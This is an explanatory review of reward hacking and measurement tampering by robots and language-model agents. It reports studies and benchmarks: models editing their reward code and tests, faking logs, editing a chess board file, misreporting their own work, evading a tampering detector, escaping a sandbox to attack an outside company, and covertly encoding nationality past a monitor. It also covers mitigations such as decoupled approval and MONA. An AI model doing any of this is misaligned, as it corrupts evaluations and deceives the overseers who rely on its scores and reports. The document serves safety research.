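Training with a reward model that makes many errors can still improve a robot's performance considerably. A test on a real robot compared RoboReward with a person who scored every attempt. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75% with the person's rewards and to 50% with RoboReward's. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 90% with the person's rewards and to 80% with RoboReward's. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

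Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false positives by rewriting the model's instruction, without retraining the model. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second vision-language model looks at the first model's mistakes and proposes a more precise instruction, which the program keeps if it scores better. The scoring gives avoiding false positives 100 times as much weight as recognising true successes.

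When the robot's task was to pick up a can and place it correctly, the original instruction produced false positives on 26.1% of the clips that showed an unfinished task. The rewritten instruction produced none, but the share of true successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These rates come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the wording, so the false positive rate on new behaviour could be higher. Robots trained with the new instructions succeeded more often, by up to 40 percentage points, which is better evidence that the rewriting helped. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

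It makes sense to weight false positives more heavily than missed successes, because rewarding failures teaches the robot to fail, while missing some successes slows learning. But if the weight is too high, the model never classifies any attempt as successful, and the robot has nothing to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues ran into this problem and had to repeat their search from several starting points to avoid it.

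Some of the best instructions contained false descriptions. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper changed how the stick looked to the model. Wording that fits a model's errors this closely may stop working if the lighting or camera changes.

More checking does not always help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images rather than control robots. They used a large model to judge how often the trained models earned reward without giving a proper answer.

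| Reward for questions about safety | Hacking rate, smallest model | Hacking rate, largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also matches keywords in a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Also looks for keywords about the image | 27.7% | 14.1% |

The last reward was meant to make the models use the image, but they could satisfy it by mentioning likely objects. For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues first used a reward that checked the answer but not whether it relied on the image. When they added a model that judged whether the answer fitted the image, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of a check matters more than how much information it adds. This is plausible, but they tried the two checks on different kinds of question. The same large model also judged answers in both training and evaluation, so part of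 the improvement may only reflect the trained models learning to satisfy that judge.

### When would this be input tampering?

Most of the failures in these experiments are misreadings. In the drawer task, the reward model, Robometer, received its frames from a camera separate from the two that guided the robot. Those frames correctly showed which drawer was open, and they would have shown the change if someone had pushed the upper drawer shut, but Robometer gave an accurate picture the wrong score.

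If the robot had knocked the scoring camera so that the upper drawer appeared where the middle one used to be, or had pulled a cloth over the cabinet, that would have been input tampering. Better training data could teach Robometer to tell the drawers apart, but not to recover what the camera no longer shows.

Some of the behaviour that Schroeder and colleagues describe is closer to the boundary of input tampering. They report that robots trained with general models learned to place objects, or the camera itself, so that the model scored the task as a success with high confidence. As with the robot hand of 2017, this is input tampering only if the resulting view is outside the range the designer intended, and a designer who mounts a camera on the robot's wrist has to expect some blocked views. The researchers do not count these cases separately, so their results don't show how often robots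 tampered with the view and how often the model scored a clear image incorrectly.

In a simulator, re-rendering could also undo some kinds of tampering. If a robot told to wipe the table dropped a napkin on a spill, the program would put the napkin back in its original place because the instruction doesn't mention it. The new picture would then show the spill. In a real kitchen, the program could not draw that picture without already knowing what was under the napkin.

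## Do language-model agents falsify the measurements that score them?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a command line, a file editor or a web browser so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It can often use the same tools to falsify the evidence used to score it. When the task is to write a program, the program, the tests that check it and the record of the results are usually all files on one computer, and the agent may be able to edit any of them.

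### From a bug report to a score

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that sorts invoices by date. The intended reward is 1 if the program sorts every possible list correctly, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every list, so ten tests each give the program a short list and check the result against the correct order. The tests write their results to a log, and a grading script returns 1 if the log shows ten passes. For other tasks, the script might compare an output file with a reference answer, time a program, or have a second language model, the judge, score the agent's final report.

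*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. An agent can earn the reward of 1 in several ways without repairing the program.

| Link | What the agent does | Invoice example | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report, output file or log | Fakes a result that the grader reads | The log shows ten passes from tests that never ran | Input tampering |
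| Tests | Weakens or removes them | The failing tests are gone | Input or signal tampering |
| Grader or stored score | Changes the code or the number | The script returns 1 whatever the log shows | Signal tampering |
| Scoring of genuine results | Writes a program that works only on the tests | The program recognises the ten lists and returns stored answers | Misreading |
| None | Copies a solution it was not supposed to use | The program works, but someone else wrote it | Other reward hacking |

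Editing a test counts as input tampering if the designer treats test results as input to the reward function, and as signal tampering if the tests are part of the reward function.

In the last row, the score is accurate for the program, which does sort invoices. It is misleading only if read as a measure of what the agent can do alone. Recent benchmarks mostly count this kind of cheating, so their rates are indirect evidence about how often agents falsify measurements.

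Some test sets do target the other rows. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems in an environment where they can easily write the test answers into their programs or edit the test files. It checks directly for edited test files and uses extra hidden tests and a judge model to catch other cheating.

Users also report such behaviour in ordinary work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them and labelled 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. These counts cannot show how often agents do this, because nobody has verified the complaints and users who believe a faked result do not report it.

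### A curriculum that ended at the reward code

In the first well-known experiment on this question, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a curriculum of tasks, each with a more serious loophole than the one before. Early on, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the last task, which was not part of the training, the model could read and edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward.

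The model trained on the curriculum changed its reward code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the curriculum never did this in 100,000 trials. The result shows that a model that learns easy ways to cheat can go on to tamper with its reward signal, though rarely. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers built every loophole on purpose and left the reward code accessible in the model's workspace.

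A year later, the testing organisation METR found similar behaviour in a commercial model that it had not trained to cheat. According to its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of difficult research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function in them. In one case, the agent was asked to make a program faster but instead interfered with how the evaluation measured time. METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

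The same model also tampered with a chess game. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the board file is input tampering because it changes the position to which the rules and scoring code are applied, without changing the rules or code themselves.

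*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

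### What counts as cheating?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating broadly. As Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) quotes the definition, cheating is an action that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. By this standard, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. Most of the models did not acknowledge the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often omitted it too.

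*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines cheating by what the assignment implies. Reading a published proof is fine if the user just wants a proof, but not if an interviewer wants to see whether the candidate can find one. Each task combines a situation that calls for honest work with a planted clue to forbidden help. In one, the agent competes with other players to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at what it shows. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not.

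Across ten categories of task, the average rate of cheating ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 47% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46%. (One category instead measures how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinion.) An agent's average is a poor predictor of its rate on any particular task. Fable 5.1, for example, cheated in every episode of the office-work category but in only 2% of the board games.

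Most of these acts were attempts to read an answer or another candidate's work. A jigsaw-counting contest comes closer to a falsified measurement. Each puzzle has about 1,000 pieces, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only an eight-digit number stored in a hidden file. An agent that submits this number gives the judges an impossible count. Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 20% of these contests, Kimi K3 in 80% and the other six agents in all of them. Those figures include agents that broke the rules only by using code to help them count.

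Agents cannot succeed honestly in that contest or in several of the other tasks, so *CheatBench* partly measures what agents do after repeated failure. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it should not look at the file because using it would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. The rates would probably be lower on tasks that the agents could finish honestly.

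### One sentence in a chess prompt

To examine how much of this is a misunderstanding, Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs had published in September 2026. The agent plays against Stockfish, which the prompt doesn't name, and can reach another chess engine from its workspace. Requesting a move from that engine counts as cheating.

Phan and colleagues changed only the prompt's description of what the test measured, from the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms to "chess ability with other players". In twenty games with each prompt, the share in which GPT-6 Astra used the engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to 0%.

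Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence asks for something obviously impossible, which leaves the agent unsure what the user expects. A person told to beat the best chess software, with an engine available, might also conclude that they were meant to use it. The new sentence clarifies the rules, but it also drops the demand to beat a top program. Even an agent that cared only about succeeding would therefore change its behaviour, because it can now do what the prompt asks by playing honestly and losing.

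A better test keeps the goal the same and adds only a rule. Phan and colleagues did this for all ten categories by appending a sentence to the usual prompt.

| Average *CheatBench* score | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual prompt | 74.9% | 47.4% | 36.7% | 46.0% |
| With a reminder to submit only one's own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 22.0% | 16.3% |
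| With "Don't cheat!" | 58.9% | 2.8% | 17.0% | 13.1% |

A clear rule removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, although winning or passing still counted just as much. Both reminders had little effect on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so ambiguity cannot be the main reason for its behaviour.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found the same mixture in a larger study of cybersecurity tasks, which tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts. Without a rule against cheating, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating, such as finding the solution on the internet. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With this prompt, the share of all runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test.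 That shift raises concern about falsified measurements because the grader runs on those computers.

The software that runs a model can also affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of episodes on average in Meta's agent program and in 96.6% when Phan and colleagues ran it in a general-purpose one. The same change made almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra.

Other agents can have an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents shared a record of their submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The effect carried over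 to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

Self-improving agents have the most direct access to their own scores. In these systems, a language model repeatedly edits its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, runs it on tasks and records the results. The system tests each new version and keeps the ones that score well. If the model is also allowed to edit the scoring code, the system can choose which version to keep based on a false score.

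*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a change that consists mostly of harmless edits but includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. Wang, Zhang and Shao had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, look for tampering in the published records of five self-improving systems. It reported at least one case in 18.3% of the rounds of editing in AFlow, 29.6% in ScientistOne, 63.1% in DGM, 73.6% in HyperAgents and 84.6% in ADAS. The tampering often persisted through the versions that led to the best agent.

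The auditor that produced these figures makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting tampered edits and harmless counterparts in real changes. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to search a whole change, it found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. One round can contain many edits, so false alarms are more common per round than per edit. If a clean round had ten edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag it 48% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, since the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering and most ordinary edits don't. False alarms also can't be that common everywhere, because AFlow's total was only 18.3%.

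The definition is also broad. Besides false scores, it includes reading data the agent was not allowed to see, attributing a result to the wrong version, and leaving out required test cases. It applies regardless of intent or whether the edit raised the score, so some cases may be ordinary programming errors. The audit therefore shows that these systems' records are unreliable, but not how often a model inflated its own score.

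### Do the newest models still cheat?

The newest models cheat much less in at least one set of tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another new Google model.

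Comparing these figures with those from *CheatBench* would exaggerate the improvement, because the tasks differ. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's test and 11% in *CheatBench*. Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are fairer and also show a large drop. According to Faisal, the older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

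These rates come from few runs, however. With five runs of each of the 25 scenarios, a rate of 0.8% is about one run out of 125. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than falsified scores. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Newer models have not always cheated less. Phan and colleagues ran two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on some of the same tasks. These older models found fewer of the planted clues and used fewer of those they found. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a similar trend in more serious rule-breaking, with GPT-6 Astra attacking out-of-bounds targets in simulated security tests more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. So the recent drop in cheating follows a period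 when more capable models cheated more, and it is too soon to tell whether it will last.

A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment using a task with an obvious planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

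On most of the other tasks in that set, Fable 5.2 rarely took the planted shortcut. But in some runs it misreported the numbers its own code used, and peralice at first dismissed the grader's warnings as errors. These false reports resemble input tampering more than opening an answer file does, and a benchmark that counts only planted shortcuts would miss them.

Phan and colleagues found no sign that suspicion made agents more honest. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they wrote that someone might be testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This is only a correlation, and finding the bait could explain it, because an agent that finds the bait has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

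### Reward, ambiguity or habit?

The benchmark results do not show agents earning reward in the reinforcement-learning sense, because the tests do not update the model and so cannot make a behaviour more likely next time. At most, the model reads a score or the word "correct". NIST, the US standards agency, therefore treats loopholes in evaluations as a separate problem from reward hacking in training, but notes that a model may use strategies it learned in training during an evaluation.

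Evidence from training itself is scarcer and more mixed. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach models coding hacks through reinforcement learning, but the models learned very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Li and colleagues' search agents, however, did learn to use a forbidden tool. The results probably differ because training can reinforce only what a model tries, and trying a listed tool is easier than finding a flaw in a grader.

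Self-improving agents fall between the two settings. Their underlying model stays the same, but the system keeps the agent versions with the highest scores, so behavior that falsifies scores can spread, much as rewarded actions become more common in reinforcement learning.

Ambiguous instructions explain much of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, since adding one sentence nearly ended it. But ambiguity doesn't explain why o3 acted against the user's intention when it could correctly identify that intention, or why Opus 5 opened a file it had just decided to leave alone.

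In Vaid's experiments, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied the same cheat when it was labelled as rejected. Agents simply pursuing the highest score should copy the accepted cheat and avoid the rejected one, so these agents were imitating what they saw, unless they expected the rejected cheat to work for them. Fable 5.2's response to the extra line in its prompt could come from trying to score well on honesty, or from reading the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

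A learned habit fits more of these results. A model trained to pass tests may keep trying to pass them wherever a prompt mentions a test, whether or not any reward follows. This habit can look like the pursuit of reward until the two lead to different actions. The experiment that gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about their grader could distinguish the habit from reward-seeking. Those beliefs affected behaviour more later in training, so a habit of passing tests may become something closer to reward-seeking as training continues.

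## Which training objectives remove the reason to falsify observations?

Some agents cheat even when told not to, so designers cannot rely on instructions alone. Designers can also change what training maximises, so that a false reading no longer increases the reward. Two proposals compute the reward from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs, which reduces what the agent gains by faking an image. Two others, decoupled approval and MONA, remove long-term planning from the agent's objective and leave it to an overseer.

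### Paying for the whole history

In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the reward depends only on the latest observation. A history-based reward function uses everything the agent has observed and done so far:

reward at step t = R(O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, …, Oₜ, Aₜ)

Everitt and colleagues show that a function of this kind can avoid input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history, so a program that contains the policy can check every action in the record against it. The program gives reward until the first mismatch and none afterward. In the gridworld, it would reward only an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops. Stepping on the fake-diamond square is a mismatch, so it ends the reward no matter how many diamonds appear in the image.

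This proof is of little practical use, because a designer who already has the policy could just install it. Designers want a function that determines from the history whether the task is done, by whatever method. For the wiping robot, such a function might detect that the spill disappeared at the moment a napkin came into view. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but gives no way to find one without knowing the policy.

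The condition can also fail when chance events affect the world, because a policy can then do the task reliably only if its observations carry enough information about the task. A robot that cannot see liquid has no reliable policy for wiping it up, so the proof does not apply.

### Paying for beliefs

Everitt and colleagues credit the second idea to Bill Hibbard's 2012 paper *Model-based Utility Functions*. An agent that plans ahead usually has a predictive model, which forecasts future observations from past ones. The model summarises the history in a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamond is, or the internal state of a neural network. Hibbard's suggestion is to compute the reward from this belief state:

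reward at step t = R(belief state at step t)

The observations now affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs.

Suppose the agent in the gridworld sees the diamond outside the goal area, puts four fakes on its lens and walks to the goal. The image shows four diamonds in the goal area, and the original reward function would give 4 per step. But the predictive model also has to forecast later images. A fifth fake would clear the lens, and the agent would then see an empty goal area and the diamond still outside it. To predict this, the model has to represent the real diamond separately from the pictures on the lens. Its belief state therefore contains no diamonds in the goal area, and the reward is 0. With the timings assumed earlier, faking in a 100-step episode now yields 0 instead of 364, while honest work still yields 97.

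This protection can fail if the predictive model changes. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, switching models lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the world has changed. Further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

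As with changes to the reward function, an agent that plans around future changes to its model may try to prevent them, even when they come from useful training, or make sure the reward function changes to match. An agent that ignores these changes has no reason to influence its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The reward function may also misread the agent's belief. A table of positions is easy to interpret, but the internal state of a neural network may consist of thousands of numbers, and the reward function could mistake "four pictures of diamonds on the lens" for four diamonds. The agent could then learn to enter belief states that score too highly, which moves the misreading from the image to the belief. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent has no reason to tamper with its model, the relationship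 between the world and the agent's beliefs at least stays stable, so a designer can in principle learn to read those beliefs.

Finally, the history may never have contained the relevant facts, and a belief state cannot hold more information than the history it summarises. Training a model to predict observations also doesn't reward it for keeping facts that no later observation could reveal. If the fakes could never come off the lens, the model could discard its information about the real diamond and predict just as well. In the kitchen, the wet patch under the napkin matters for prediction only if someone might lift the napkin or the liquid might soak through.

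The designer can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is done. The robot then has a reason to lift the napkin and look. This works only if the robot can get a clear view.

Everitt and colleagues make a theoretical case for belief-based rewards but leave open whether training can produce beliefs that a reward function can read. The tomato-watering experiment offers some indirect support, because the researchers supplied a model that did roughly what a good belief state would do. However, the agent did not have to learn that model.

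### Asking about a different action

Decoupled approval changes which action the feedback is about and leaves the evidence unchanged. An overseer rates a possible action by how good its long-term consequences would be, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating now.

The formal setting is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process of Kumar and colleagues, in which each step has three parts:

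1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the overseer a query k.
2. The overseer's true reply is δ(s, k).
3. The world moves to state s′, and the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

The function c describes the corruption. The designer chooses the kind of query and reply but cannot control c. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action and the reply is its reward.

Since no agent can learn reliably if every kind of corruption is possible, Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption adds an amount that depends on the new state but not on the query:

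reply received = δ(s, k) + shift(s′)

A button that adds 10 to every score would fit this assumption. One test case has two actions, an honest one with a true approval of 1 and a tampering one with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next approval score the agent receives, whichever action that score is for. In decoupled approval, the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately from the same policy, which gives four combinations.

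| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Reply received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

If the agent always asks about the action it takes, only the top and bottom rows occur. Tampering then gets 10 and honesty gets 1, so training favours tampering. If the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, and is equally likely to take each action, queries about honesty average 6 and queries about tampering average 5, which matches the difference of 1 in true approval.

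The same cancellation occurs with any number of actions. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the reply times g(k), where g(k) is the direction that makes action k more likely. In symbols, g(k) is the gradient of log π(k | s). The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + shift(s′)) × g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × g(k)] + E[shift(s′)] × E[g(k)].

The last term can be split into two averages because the shift depends on the action taken, g depends on the query, and the agent draws the two independently. The average of g is

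Σ π(k | s) × g(k) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as with honest feedback. If the query is always the action taken, the shift and g(k) depend on the same choice, and the split is no longer valid.

Individual updates still contain the shift, so tampering makes learning noisier even though it has no average effect.

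Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, needs an extra correction. The policy changes during training, and in periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering. Over training as a whole, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated replies, even though the action taken and the action queried are drawn independently at every step. Uesato and colleagues remove this effect by giving rarer queries larger updates. In the two-action case, the corrected method favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary, non-decoupled approval.

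Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the overseer's own true return in all of them. The same method without decoupling reached that level in 35% of them.

### Apples and movable blocks

REALab tests these ideas in a harder setting, a set of three-dimensional simulated tasks in which an agent with a first-person view moves around and picks up apples. The simulation stores each reply as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object.

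In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues simulated the overseer with a neural network trained on the task with true rewards. The simulated overseer did not penalise touching the blocks, since a real overseer might not recognise every form of tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value written.

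| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
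| Ordinary, with protected true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The benchmark is the agent in the last row, which gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, while agents that looked only one step ahead and learned from approval tampered in 18% or 26%. These agents collected apples until their route brought them close to a block, then grabbed it. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. It clearly raised the true return for Q-learning, but the gain of 0.3 for policy gradients is weak evidence, because each result averages only two training runs and returns varied by up to 1 between runs.

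The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability that it was tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate exceeded 50%. The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent whose behavior was not in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector did reduce tampering by the agent with protected rewards, from 6% to 2%, so it seems to have worked as long as the agent had nothing to gain by evading it.

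A second task shows how much the overseer matters. The researchers trained its simulated overseer to disapprove of tampering, and every approval agent, with or without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the ordinary agent.

### What if the overseer sees a false picture?

These experiments are better evidence about signal tampering than about input tampering, because the blocks held the overseer's reply while the overseer received the agent's view directly. The formal model has the same limit because, as Kumar and colleagues note, it corrupts the reply but assumes that the state and query reach the overseer intact. REALab can also store an overseer's measurements in movable blocks, but the approval agents did not need these measurement blocks.

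A false image can change which action the overseer prefers. Once a napkin covers the spill, an overseer who watches through the camera will rate wiping lower and standing still higher. This shift depends on which action the overseer is asked about, so it does not cancel. Decoupling could still help earlier, while the spill is in view. The rating for "drop a napkin" then reflects what the overseer thinks of that action, and the clean image that would follow cannot raise it.

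Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails whenever an action raises the feedback for queries about that action, for instance when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. They suspect the method can tolerate some violations if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they have not proved it. They also assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate. Decoupling makes accurate rating harder because the overseer has to imagine the results of actions that the agent may never take.

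### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, drop the separate query and rely on the short horizon. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is a forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer sees the point of each step.

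MONA targets reward hacks that need at least two steps, such as blocking a camera and then exploiting the blocked view. Under the path test, an ordinary agent may have a reason to influence every later state and reward. Training scores a MONA agent's action without counting later rewards, so no path through those rewards leads to anything the agent maximises. The agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step. This can matter a lot, as in REALab, where approval agents grabbed nearby blocks and a single move immediately changed the reply.

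Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a form of input tampering in a four-by-four gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The observed reward is 1 per box, minus 0.01 per step, while the intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can get both boxes into the hole. The extra steps reduce the observed reward by a few hundredths of a point, but the second box adds 1.

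The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, and in some tests added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

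The MONA paper repeats the comparison with neural-network policies trained by PPO. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box, while agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick under MONA. So MONA both keeps the agent from discovering the trick and stops rewarding it once the agent knows it.

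In another version, the agent needed up to three translucent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent blocking the camera. A designer could therefore allow some planning, but would have to guess how many steps the shortest trick takes.

Camera Dropbox is a favourable test for MONA because the approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly. The experiment shows that one-step training gives the agent no reason to block the camera, but it does not show that a real overseer could provide such good guidance.

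### Tests that a model writes for itself

Two more experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, with approval that was far from perfect. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when it passed those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model writing the tests and program was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

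After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers scored both methods the same way, and the only difference was that MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the program's later success.

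In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the generated data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a score of 1 for each match and −1 for each miss, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor did not detect this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

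This protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The summary-writing model learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. The wiping robot's overseer would face the same problem if they waited for the next camera image before rating an action. Raters in ordinary human feedback can benefit from seeing what happens next, but under MONA, letting them do so again gives the model a reason to falsify what they see.

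### What does the short horizon cost?

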